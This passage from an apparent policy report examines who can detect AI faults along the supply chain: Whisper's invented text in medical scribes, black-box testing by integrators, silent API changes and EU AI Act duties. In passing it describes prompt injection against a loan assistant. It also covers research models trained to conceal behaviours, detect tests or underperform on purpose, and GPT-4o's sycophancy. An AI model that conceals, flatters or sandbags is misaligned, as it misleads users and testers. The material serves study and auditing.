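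When the developer cannot see the traffic, the duty to monitor naturally falls to the host. But the host has to be willing to act against its own customer. AWS has many customers and can afford to lose one that breaks the rules. Palantir does a lot of business with the American government and, as Albergotti reports, has a principle of not trying to control how the government uses its technology. Making Palantir responsible for enforcing Anthropic's usage policy would require it to abandon that principle with one of its most important customers.

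Even a willing host would find only some kinds of harm. Abuse checks are meant to catch customers who break the rules, and the bank breaks none if its loan assistant summarises payslips badly. If the assistant ran on Bedrock, AWS would have no obvious reason to examine its suggestions, and Anthropic would learn of the fault only if the integrator or the bank reported it.

Using several hosts can also leave each company with only part of the evidence that a single developer might have seen in full. If the 2025 spies had split their work between Bedrock, another cloud and Anthropic's own API, each company would have seen only a few of the targets. The companies could still have found the campaign by sharing what they saw, but only if their contracts with customers allowed it.

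Resale adds more companies to the chain. Defence contractors sell the government products that include Claude and products they built with its help. When Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude from their systems, and the health department told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". That instruction suggests the department had no complete list of where it was using Claude, and Anthropic could hardly have supplied one for products that other companies had built and sold.

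## Whisper in hospitals: a published model the developer cannot follow

Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon did with Claude, but it knew who its customer was and could argue about the contract. The developer of an open-weights model often has no customer or contract. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech-to-text model that anyone can download. Whisper does far fewer things than GPT or Claude, but companies have built it into call centres, voice assistants, captioning tools and software that writes doctors' notes.

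Whisper has an encoder, which converts sound into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write text one piece at a time. The decoder has also learned which words usually follow which. When someone speaks clearly, the sound mostly determines the text. During silence or background noise, the decoder relies almost entirely on these word patterns and may write a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, which engineers call a hallucination.

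### The 2023 tests

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first large outside test of the problem in *Careless Whisper*. They used 13,140 clips, averaging about ten seconds, from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people retell fairy tales, describe pictures and talk about their lives. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others formed a comparison group.

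The team sent the clips to Whisper in April 2023 and again in May. Invented text usually changed between runs while correct text stayed the same, so software could pick out suspicious clips for people to check. When one speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", Whisper added a line about softened butter in one run and a line about egg wash in the other. The team confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. The method missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the true rate was probably higher.

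Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful. Some added violence to an innocent story, and others included false names, relationships or illnesses. Others made the speaker sound like a video presenter. For example, Whisper ended a sentence about Cinderella by thanking viewers for watching.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from the comparison group. Pauses probably explain much of the gap. On average, 41% of a clip from someone with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for other speakers, and Whisper was more likely to invent text in clips with a larger share of silence. Stroke can cause aphasia, so stroke patients are more exposed to this fault than most people, and they also see doctors often.

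A rate of 1.4% sounds low partly because the clips were so short. A 15-minute consultation contains 90 ten-second stretches. If each stretch independently had a 1.4% chance of containing an invention, roughly seven in ten consultations would contain at least one. Real consultations would not follow this sum exactly, but a rate near 1% per clip can be compatible with a much higher rate for whole recordings.

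In December 2023 Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 clips again, and only 12 still led Whisper to invent text. The same clips had failed in 312 of 374 earlier runs, so luck can't explain the drop. The researchers credited updates that OpenAI had made in late November. The tests used OpenAI's hosted service, which the company could change for every customer at once. An integrator running its own downloaded copy had to notice an update and install it.

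Five competing companies' services did not invent comparable text on the 187 clips. The comparison is biased in their favor, because the team had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them. Still, it suggests that transcription software didn't have to fail in this way.

### Thirty thousand clinicians

In October 2024 the Associated Press published *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), an investigation for which the reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. One, who studied public meetings, found invented text in eight of every ten transcriptions he inspected. Another found it in nearly all of his 26,000 transcripts. The investigation is not fully independent of the Koenecke study, because Hilke Schellmann co-wrote both.

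The investigation focused mainly on medicine. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, had used Whisper to build an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the note for the patient's record. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the scribe, and it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla was the integrator and the hospitals were the deployers.

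OpenAI had more or less advised against this use. In *Whisper*'s model card, the documentation that accompanies the model's files, it warns that transcriptions may contain text nobody spoke. It recommends against using the model in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and strongly recommends testing it in the intended setting first. Doctors decide on treatment partly by reading notes, including notes that colleagues signed months earlier, so a scribe can influence treatment even if, as Nabla could reply, it only writes notes and leaves decisions to the doctor.

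The warning also became somewhat weaker as others redistributed the model. Microsoft's cloud catalogue entry for it, *openai-whisper-large*, recommends only "caution in high-risk domains".

After the AP story, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox (*OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*) that the company's usage policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses of Whisper through its API. For the open model, the spokesperson pointed to the recommendations in the model card. A medical software company that sends recordings to OpenAI must therefore follow its policies or risk losing its account, while one that downloads the model has only advice. Fox mentions one API customer, Hint Health, which added Whisper in 2023 so that doctors could record consultations. OpenAI could at least have asked Hint Health how it was using the model.

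### Nabla's defence

Nabla (2024) replied that it knew about Whisper's weaknesses and had spent three years and $5 million dealing with them. It said its staff had collected and annotated 7,000 hours of medical conversations and used them to train its own version of the model. It also reported wider use than the AP had, with 45,000 clinicians, 85 organisations and 9 million consultations. Two days later, Nabla (2024) reported that its model had produced no invented text on the 187 clips from the Koenecke study.

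Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a bulletin from an organisation that shares security information among healthcare companies, cautioned against assuming that Nabla's product had inherited Whisper's faults. That caution is fair. The 187 clips are decent evidence that retraining helped, but weaker evidence that the product was safe, because Nabla ran the test itself, on interviews rather than consultations, and a retrained model may fail on different clips from the original. OpenAI's own service had already stopped failing on most of the 187.

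Nabla also described a check on each finished note. Software splits the note into single facts, and a language model looks for evidence of each one in the transcript and in Nabla's information about the patient. This should catch a summary that adds a drug the transcript doesn't mention. It is much less likely to catch an invented sentence in the transcript itself, because the language model may accept that sentence as evidence.

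To catch those, Nabla relied on clinicians, who review each note soon after the visit. The company used their edits and comments to find errors and improve the model, and said that users had never reported hallucination as a significant problem. Edits provide evidence from real consultations with little extra work, and OpenAI has no comparable evidence. But they record only the errors that clinicians notice, so they can't establish the total. If edits reveal 60 inventions in 10,000 notes, the true number is a little over 60 if clinicians catch nearly all of them, and 300 if they catch one in five.

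A recording would settle the matter, but Nabla erased the audio by default. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the AP, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Nabla defended the practice on privacy grounds, saying that clinicians had overwhelmingly opposed storing every consultation. It let them save individual recordings if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Some patients would object to sharing even one recording. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told the AP that she had refused to let a health network share the audio of her child's appointment with technology companies.

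A hospital could keep a sample of recordings rather than all or none. It could ask randomly chosen patients for permission, keep their recordings for a few weeks, have people compare them with the notes, and then delete them. Nabla's opt-in recordings could be a start, but clinicians choose which visits to save, so rushed, noisy or distressing visits may be missing.

### Medical transcription in 2025 and 2026

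Whisper has remained popular. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) counts about 4.6 million monthly downloads of the large-v3 version, roughly eight times as many as for its nearest open rival. When given 42 recordings of an empty room, large-v3 produced words for 62% of them.

Outsiders could develop repairs only because OpenAI published the model's files, and several now exist. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) describes one that cut invented text on audio without speech by more than 80%. Aparin, Popov and colleagues reduced the rate for large-v3 from 87% to 27% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). Zolkepli trained a version that wrote words for only 2.4% of the empty-room recordings but for 48% of real recordings without a voice.

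A model can also transcribe too little. One Malay version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested had learned to ignore noise, and it wrote nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech. In a clinic, omitting a word can be as dangerous as inventing one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that a patient in England read in a scribe's summary that they had demyelination, a kind of nerve damage. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe had dropped the "null".

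That case came from Healthwatch England, the official patients' watchdog. Another scribe recorded advice to keep taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor mentioned. Healthwatch England began its research after patients complained about errors in their records (*What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, 2026). By August 2026 the English health service was using 27 different scribes, and the medicines regulator had classified none as a medical device. Suppliers on the health service's official register certify their own compliance with its safety standards, according to Hassey and Gooch's *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story* (2026).

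Tests elsewhere had similar results. Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that Ontario's auditor general reviewed trials of scribes that the provincial government had recommended and found that the scribes regularly produced wrong, incomplete or invented information. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a study that ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint.

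Human notes contain mistakes too, so an AI scribe can be an improvement without being perfect. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a small trial in which reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes. They scored the AI's notes higher overall (37.1 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians') but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a trial in which two scribes eased some signs of burnout among doctors but continued to make clinically significant errors.

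These results concern finished products, many of which may not use Whisper, so they do not show that OpenAI's model caused the errors. The splint error probably did not come from transcription, because the clinician did say "splint" before changing course. The word "null" could have been dropped during transcription or summarization, and someone with the recording, the transcript and the note could quickly check which.

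### Who could have found out what

| Question | OpenAI | Nabla and the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Does Whisper write text when nobody is speaking? | Yes, by playing it silence and noise | Yes, in the same way |
| Do companies use it in medicine? | Yes, from their advertising and the press | They already know |
| How often does the scribe make errors in real consultations? | No | Yes, if they keep some recordings |
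| Did an error begin in the transcript or in the summary? | No | Yes, with the recording and the transcript |
| Did a wrong note affect a patient's treatment? | No | The hospital may be able to, from later records |

OpenAI had actual knowledge of the fault, which it described in the model card. But it gave no rate there and did not mention that pauses make invented text more likely. OpenAI could have measured both with very little effort, and the figures would have been much more useful to a maker of medical software than a general caution. It could also have found out about medical use by searching the web, because scribe companies name their hospital customers to attract more. After October 2024, OpenAI could hardly have avoided knowing about it.

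Only Nabla and the hospitals could measure what happened in the consulting room. A hospital could stage consultations with actors, as auditors and researchers have done, and have some of them pause as stroke patients do. But staged visits leave out much of what makes real ones difficult. By deleting recordings, Nabla lost the best evidence about its own product and left patients unable to prove that a note was wrong, though in England patients have often been the ones to notice such errors.

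### After the files are out

OpenAI published Whisper's files under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use, change and redistribute them, including in commercial products. The software is provided "AS IS" and without warranties. Users don't have to register or report a purpose, so OpenAI cannot learn from the licence who has accepted it.

The developer learns little more from download counts. Most people get Whisper from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts requests for particular files and collects no information from the user. A company whose servers fetch the model each time they start may add thousands of downloads, while another may download it once and transcribe a million consultations. In *Analytics for model downloads*, a thread on the site's forum, James, who had published a model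 with a million downloads, reported having "no way of answering" when people asked how others were using it.

A developer can pay for more detail. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes logs that give the time of each request, the country and region, and a scrambled code in place of the user's name or internet address. If Nabla had downloaded Whisper in Paris, OpenAI might have seen that someone there had done so. The logs would not have shown that the model was for use in hospitals, and OpenAI could not have bought transcripts at any price.

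Many copies never appear in those logs. OpenASR distributes a converted version, *Whisper Large v3*, under the same licence, with no download count. OpenRouter's *Whisper Large V3* lists three hosting companies that offer the model, at a price of less than one cent for a 15-minute consultation. These companies receive the audio and could look for medical use if their contracts allowed it, but OpenAI receives nothing.

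That leaves the developer with public sources such as product pages, scientific papers, newspapers and complaints. These are useful, since most of what is known about Whisper in hospitals came from them. But they mainly cover large companies that advertise, and would miss a clinic whose IT manager installed Whisper on a spare computer.

OpenAI would accomplish very little by removing Whisper's files from Hugging Face. The Apache licence is irrevocable, existing copies would keep working, and anyone could upload them again. Removal also wouldn't affect the models that developers have trained on Whisper's transcripts. Zolkepli argues that these models inherit Whisper's tendency to produce text during silence, even when their makers filter invented text out of the training data.

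### More duties before release, or none after it

OpenAI concedes in the model card that once it has released a model, it is "impossible to restrict access to only 'intended' uses". One could conclude that a developer's duties should end at publication, because it can't monitor how others use the model or switch off their copies. The integrator has the files, chose the use, and has read the warning or should have. Holding the developer responsible for every later product might also lead it to keep its models private, and integrators would then lose the access that let Nabla retrain Whisper and let outsiders repair it.

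The same concession also supports the opposite conclusion, because a developer that can't correct its mistakes after release should look harder for them beforehand, much as an engineer tests a satellite more thoroughly than a car. Ending all duties at release would also reward a company for giving up the ability to limit harm. EU law relaxes some, but not all, duties for open-source models.

The case for more testing before release seems stronger, at least for faults that appear in almost any use, as Whisper's does. Every recording contains pauses, and a developer can test a model on silence without knowing anything about hospitals. Saunders told the AP that the problem seemed solvable if OpenAI made it a priority. Perhaps it was, but the Malay model shows that an easy fix can create another fault. A law that only forbade invented text might therefore encourage developers to publish models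 that drop words. It would be better to require them to measure both faults, fix what they reasonably can, and publish the rates of each.

Beyond that, there is little argument for testing before release. OpenAI could not have tested Whisper for every profession in 99 languages, and it did not have 7,000 hours of medical conversations. The company that sells a scribe should be the one to test it on drug names or on consultations with stroke patients.

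After release, a developer can still add new findings to the model card, answer credible reports and publish corrected versions without knowing who its users are. When Fox wrote about Whisper, a user had just asked on OpenAI's discussion board whether the next model would hallucinate less than large-v3, and nobody had replied. Warnings on a web page have limited reach because servers can download a model automatically, without anyone reading the page. If OpenAI replaced the old files with corrected ones under the same name, many of those servers would download the new version automatically. But a scribe's maker could then find that its product had changed after it had finished testing the old version.

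## What an integrator can find out about a model it cannot inspect

OpenAI had published Whisper's files, so Nabla could retrain the model and keep a copy that never changed. The company that makes the bank's loan assistant rents its model through an API and has only black-box access. Suppose the company has six weeks to test the assistant before the bank's officers start using it.

The company can learn a lot in six weeks. The bank has thousands of old loan files whose figures its staff have already checked, so the company can count how often the assistant misreads an income. It can submit blurred scans, payslips in other languages and bank statements with a page missing. It can also plant errors in a few summaries and see whether officers notice. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, partly because black-box tests show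 how a system would behave in practice. An integrator's tests show this too, and they cover the whole product, including the system prompt and the integrator's own software.

Other questions are harder or impossible to answer from outside.

| What the company wants to know | What it can find out through the API |
|---|---|
| How often does the assistant misread payslips like the bank's? | A good estimate, from files that staff have checked |
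| Does the applicant's name affect the suggestion? | Whether it does in the files and with the names the company tries |
| Why did the assistant refuse to read a file? | Usually not whether the model or a separate safety filter was responsible |
| Did the model learn from biased lending records? | Very little, because only the developer has the training data |
| Has the developer already seen this fault? | Only what the developer publishes or agrees to tell it |
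| Does the model behave badly in some rare situation? | Only what happens in the situations the company thinks of trying |

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose the company draws 3,000 old applications at random, runs each through the assistant once, and finds no serious error. The assistant may still make serious errors, just not often. If it fails on a share p of all applications, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that chance is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An assistant with a higher failure rate would be less likely to pass. The company can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than about 0.1%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same limit.

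An error rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 serious errors in a million conversations. To lower the upper limit on the error rate to one in a million, the company would need about three million tests without a failure. If a person takes three minutes to check each answer, 3,000 tests take 150 hours, and three million would take one person about 75 years. Software can do some of the checking, but then the company has to know how many errors the software misses. One serious error in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

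Casper, Kolt and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Here the company has assumed that its tests are independent and resemble the applications the assistant will receive.

Running 300 applications ten times each would give fewer than 3,000 independent tests. If the assistant's errors depend mostly on the document, the company has effectively tested 300 cases, and the limit is closer to 1%.

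Unrepresentative tests can be a bigger problem. Perhaps the bank used to lend only through its branches and will now also accept online applications from self-employed people with untidy records. If these people make up 2% of future applicants and the assistant fails on one in ten of their files, the overall failure rate is at least 0.2%, twice the supposed limit. The assistant could still have passed all 3,000 of the company's tests if none of them included such a file.

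The upper limit on the failure rate is also higher for any smaller group. If 5% of the test files come from recent immigrants, the company has only 150 tests of how the assistant treats them. Even if the assistant passes all 150, its failure rate for recent immigrants could still be as high as about 2%.

The calculation is almost irrelevant if an applicant wants to cheat. The applicant could hide an instruction to approve the loan in the white space of a bank statement, an attack known as prompt injection. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) reports that security researchers found in 2025 that Perplexity's Comet browser could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. A failure rate measured on honest applicants does not limit how often such an attack will succeed, because the attacker can keep trying until something works.

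### Bias that the answers may not reveal

Comparing paired applications with different names may not show whether the assistant is biased. Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still rely on biased reasoning.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) supports that warning. A steering vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept. Auditors with access to a model's internals can add the vector to the model's internal activity as it runs, and if the decision changes, the model is sensitive to the concept. This method often showed substantial bias where changing the input had shown little. The researchers then changed the input in a different way and confirmed that the bias was a real risk, so an integrator could have found some of it without access to the internals if it had known what to change. For example,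 the shops and remittances on a bank statement may indicate an applicant's background much more strongly than a name does.

Asking a model whether it takes sex or ethnicity into account is not a reliable way to find out. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained a model to keep the user's gender secret. When a user asked, the model replied that it had no information, while its internal activity strongly indicated "female". The researchers chose that example for its clarity, so it does not show how often their methods for eliciting secrets work.

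Access to the internals could also provide evidence that a bias is absent, which black-box tests rarely can. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would have no basis for that flattery. An auditor could likewise check whether the applicant's ethnicity can be detected in the model's internal activity. The loan company, which lacks this access, can only submit more pairs of files and check for differences in the results.

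### Searching for hidden behaviour

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote mostly about which techniques each kind of access makes possible. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later measured how much some of those techniques help. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One version flattered every user, another invented citations, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy.

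An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that used another model to write many different openings for the target to continue as plain text. None of the five tools that read or altered the target's internals did as well, and one of them, meant to make the target more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%. The agent wasted time on false leads because the altered models reported faults they did not have.

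This is encouraging for integrators, because it suggests that well-designed tests of a model's outputs can find more than a crude inspection of its internals. But the three best tools work by making the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or begin its answer with words the auditor has chosen, and an API built only for chat may allow none of these. On the models that had learned to conceal their behaviour best, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

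An integrator cannot infer from these figures its chance of finding a hidden fault in a commercial model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour, which may have made it easier to find than one that arises by accident. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator might find more.

Behaviour that depends on who is asking is especially hard to find. One group of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to say it worked for Anthropic. A loan company would have the same difficulty finding a fault that appeared only when an applicant mentioned a certain employer.

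A model may also behave differently because it detects a test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on models that do this, and one of the behaviours Sheshadri's team planted appears only when the model infers that it is producing artificial training data. They also cite an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Researchers built these models for experiments, so the results show that a model can mislead its testers, but not how often commercial models do.

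The loan company can at least make its tests harder for a capable model to recognise. It can send real files instead of invented applicants with round salaries and addresses on "Test Street", and use the same system prompt as the finished product. It can also compare the assistant's behaviour during testing with its behaviour in the first weeks of real use.

### When the model changes after the test

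These results describe the model as it was during those six weeks. The company that runs the model can change it later, and the integrator may not know.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to check whether the model behind an API has changed. Before a model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and some APIs report the highest of these probabilities. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a company offers a particular model). The probabilities always fluctuate slightly, so the researchers looked for large, lasting shifts.

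They found 37 suspected changes, none of which the providers had disclosed. Of these, 34 affected open-weights models. A hosting company can compress such a model to save money or run it with different software, even though customers might expect it to stay the same because its files are public. The team found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints but two suspected changes across the four endpoints it tracked on Microsoft's Azure. Integrators therefore have reason to consider who runs a model as well as who made it.

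The researchers could not verify the changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Some of the shifts may reflect new hardware with little effect on the answers. The study is still better evidence of silent changes than a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions by Chen and colleagues, because those versions were openly different.

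Hourly checks with this method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. But only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, reported the probabilities it needs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) avoided needing them by looking for prompts where two possible next tokens are almost tied. When given such a prompt repeatedly at its least random setting, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that it returns the same token every time. The team found usable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tried.

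An alarm of this kind can show the loan company when to rerun its loan tests, but the company would still have to run them to find out whether its assistant has become worse. As *You've Changed* (2025) notes about a similar method, the alarm can reveal that the model has changed but not what caused a change in the application.

Developers now offer more protection against silent changes than they once did. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed version, and a new version gets a new ID. Some older Claude models have short names that switch to the newest version automatically, so an integrator that wants stability should avoid those. But Anthropic can still change the software around the model, including its safety classifiers and the system that directs requests, and it says this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. A difference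 that is minor for most customers could matter to a bank if, for instance, a new classifier blocked statements listing purchases at a gun shop.

OpenAI also offers dated versions, but retires them. It will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, but it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old model and its replacement before switching. The loan company will therefore have to repeat much of its six weeks of testing every year or two.

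### What harmless fine-tuning can do

The loan company may fine-tune the model on old loan files. The company's tests would probably show that the assistant had become better at summarising payslips, but might not show that it had also become worse at refusing dangerous requests.

Fine-tuning typically changes weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, throughout the model. Training on one subject can therefore affect answers on others. This helps explain why fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident, as Qi and colleagues (2024) found. Betley and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) found that training on a narrow task can cause misbehaviour well outside that task.

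An integrator can check whether fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals without understanding why this happens. It can send the same few hundred harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one, and compare how many each refuses. A fall from 98% to 80% would be a good reason to reconsider the training, even if the loan officers using the model would never make such requests, because an applicant could hide one in a document. The developer could run the same comparison automatically whenever a customer fine-tunes a model on its servers, without knowing what the product was for.

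OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. Existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027, although their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models. The closure will prevent some accidents, but integrators that still want to fine-tune may move to open-weights models, whose developers can neither run the comparison nor see the result.

### What developers tell integrators

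Testing would be easier if integrators knew what developers had already found in their own tests. If a developer disclosed that its model confuses gross and net pay in tables, for example, the loan company could test for that first instead of discovering it after 2,000 files. Casper and colleagues likewise argue that an auditor who knows the results of internal tests can concentrate on what those tests left out.

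*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers have become less forthcoming. It scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changed questions and newly added companies, but the index also found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

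Most companies publish many test scores for their models, but outsiders often cannot tell how the companies ran the tests or repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions may score well on a published test of financial reasoning and do worse on the loan company's files. Those files are therefore valuable for testing partly because they have never been public.

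An integrator can also use the index to choose a supplier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic were in the middle. A high score means the integrator has less to discover for itself, though it does not make the model safer. The EU's AI Act requires developers to give integrators some documentation.

### What integrators publish and record

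There is less evidence about what integrators do with the information they have. Staufer and colleagues examined public documents on 30 widely used agents, including 13 that businesses use to automate work. Most of the companies behind these agents build on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The companies disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. The gaps were largest for the business products, where 69 of 104 safety fields were empty.

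An empty field does not prove that nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents themselves, and only four companies gave them substantive comments. A company may have extensive test results that it shows only to paying customers. The survey evidence they cite concerns adoption. McKinsey found in mid-2025 that 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents, but that figure does not show how carefully the organisations tested them.

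HubSpot sells software for sales and marketing. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and its customers set them up by filling in templates. HubSpot has security certificates and has hired a firm to test its systems by attacking them, but it has published neither the method nor the results of the test. Staufer and colleagues conclude that HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, while its customers cannot inspect the model. There is thus much the same lack of information between HubSpot and its customers as between OpenAI and HubSpot.

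Integrators may also fail to keep the records they would need to investigate a complaint. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Piernot and Jankov, 2026) reports that companies often log what they send to an AI service and what comes back, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the settings. This is the judgement of two practitioners, not a survey result, so it does not show how common the problem is.

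Suppose a loan company's assistant suggests refusing an applicant in March, and the applicant complains in November. By then the company has switched to a newer model, rewritten the system prompt twice and raised the minimum income. If the company kept only the application and the suggestion, it cannot repeat the decision or tell which change would have altered it. It also cannot give the developer a useful report, because the developer would first ask which version of the model was involved.

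The missing details would take up little space compared with the bank statements the loan company already stores. But the developer has some of them. A model ID does not record which safety classifier was running in March, so the company would need a developer such as Anthropic to keep a dated log of classifier changes and share it.

### What OpenAI missed in GPT-4o

A developer can miss a serious fault even with access to the training data, the model's internals and its own unpublished results. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update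 three days after its release.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that it was one of five major updates to ChatGPT's custom version of GPT-4o, so the company had experience with such releases. Its automated tests "generally looked good", according to a passage Willison quotes. He thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust those tests and trials with some users over the informal impressions of people who had tried the model.

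OpenAI's complete access to the model did not help, because the tests it relied on did not measure the fault well enough. An integrator with black-box access could have measured it in its own product. The loan company could submit a set of applications twice, once with a note that the officer likes the applicant and once with a note that the officer has doubts, and count how often the model's suggestion changes. OpenAI's advantage was that it could afterwards restore the earlier version for everyone within days. It also promised to let more users test models before release, which would help most if some of them were integrators with such tests.

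### Managing a fault without explaining it

An integrator can often protect people from a model's failures without knowing their cause. If the loan company suspects that the model is biased against certain districts, it can remove addresses before sending the file. It can have ordinary software calculate the ratio of debt to income, so that the ratio doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic. It can also limit the assistant to summarising files, so that it doesn't suggest a decision. HubSpot similarly uses permissions to limit which tools and records its agents can use.

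These measures have limits. A bank statement full of payments to local shops may reveal the district even without an address. Human review helps most with visible errors. If the assistant makes an error in 1% of files and officers catch nine out of ten, errors remain in only 0.1% of files. But an officer is much more likely to notice a missing page than a plausible income that is slightly wrong. Clinicians who check notes from AI scribes have the same difficulty. Before launch, the loan company planted errors to measure how many the officers caught. It should keep doing so, because officers may become less careful as they get used to the assistant.

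The integrator can also switch to another model. Nine of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied let users choose among different developers' models. A loan company that has kept its test files can run them on three competing models in a few days and pick the one with the fewest serious errors. The new model may have faults that the old tests do not cover, so the company should introduce it gradually and compare the results. Switching may protect the bank's applicants, but other products built on the old model will still have the fault unless the company reports it to the developer.

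## The EU AI Act: dividing duties along the chain

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, requires developers to document their models for the companies that build on them. In the EU, then, the loan company does not depend entirely on a developer's goodwill for information about a model. The Act assigns duties by role, so a company's duties depend mainly on what it does and only sometimes on what it knows.

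Under the Act, the developer is the provider of a model, and the integrator is the provider of an AI system. The strictest rules for systems apply to listed "high-risk" uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. An assistant that suggests whether to grant a loan is therefore high-risk. A version that only summarised documents might not be, because the Act exempts some preparatory work, but the exemption doesn't apply if the software profiles the applicant.

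| Company | Role under the Act | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model; for the most capable models, also test for large-scale risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Loan company | Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test accuracy, keep logs, monitor the product after sale, report serious incidents | December 2027 |
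| Bank | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the assistant, monitor it, suspend it if it becomes a risk | December 2027 |

Claude's work on classified military networks falls outside the Act, which exempts purely military systems.

### What the developer must hand over

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to prepare two sets of documents, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. The first covers how the developer trained and tested the model, including the test results, and goes on request to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The second must give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties, subject to protection for trade secrets.

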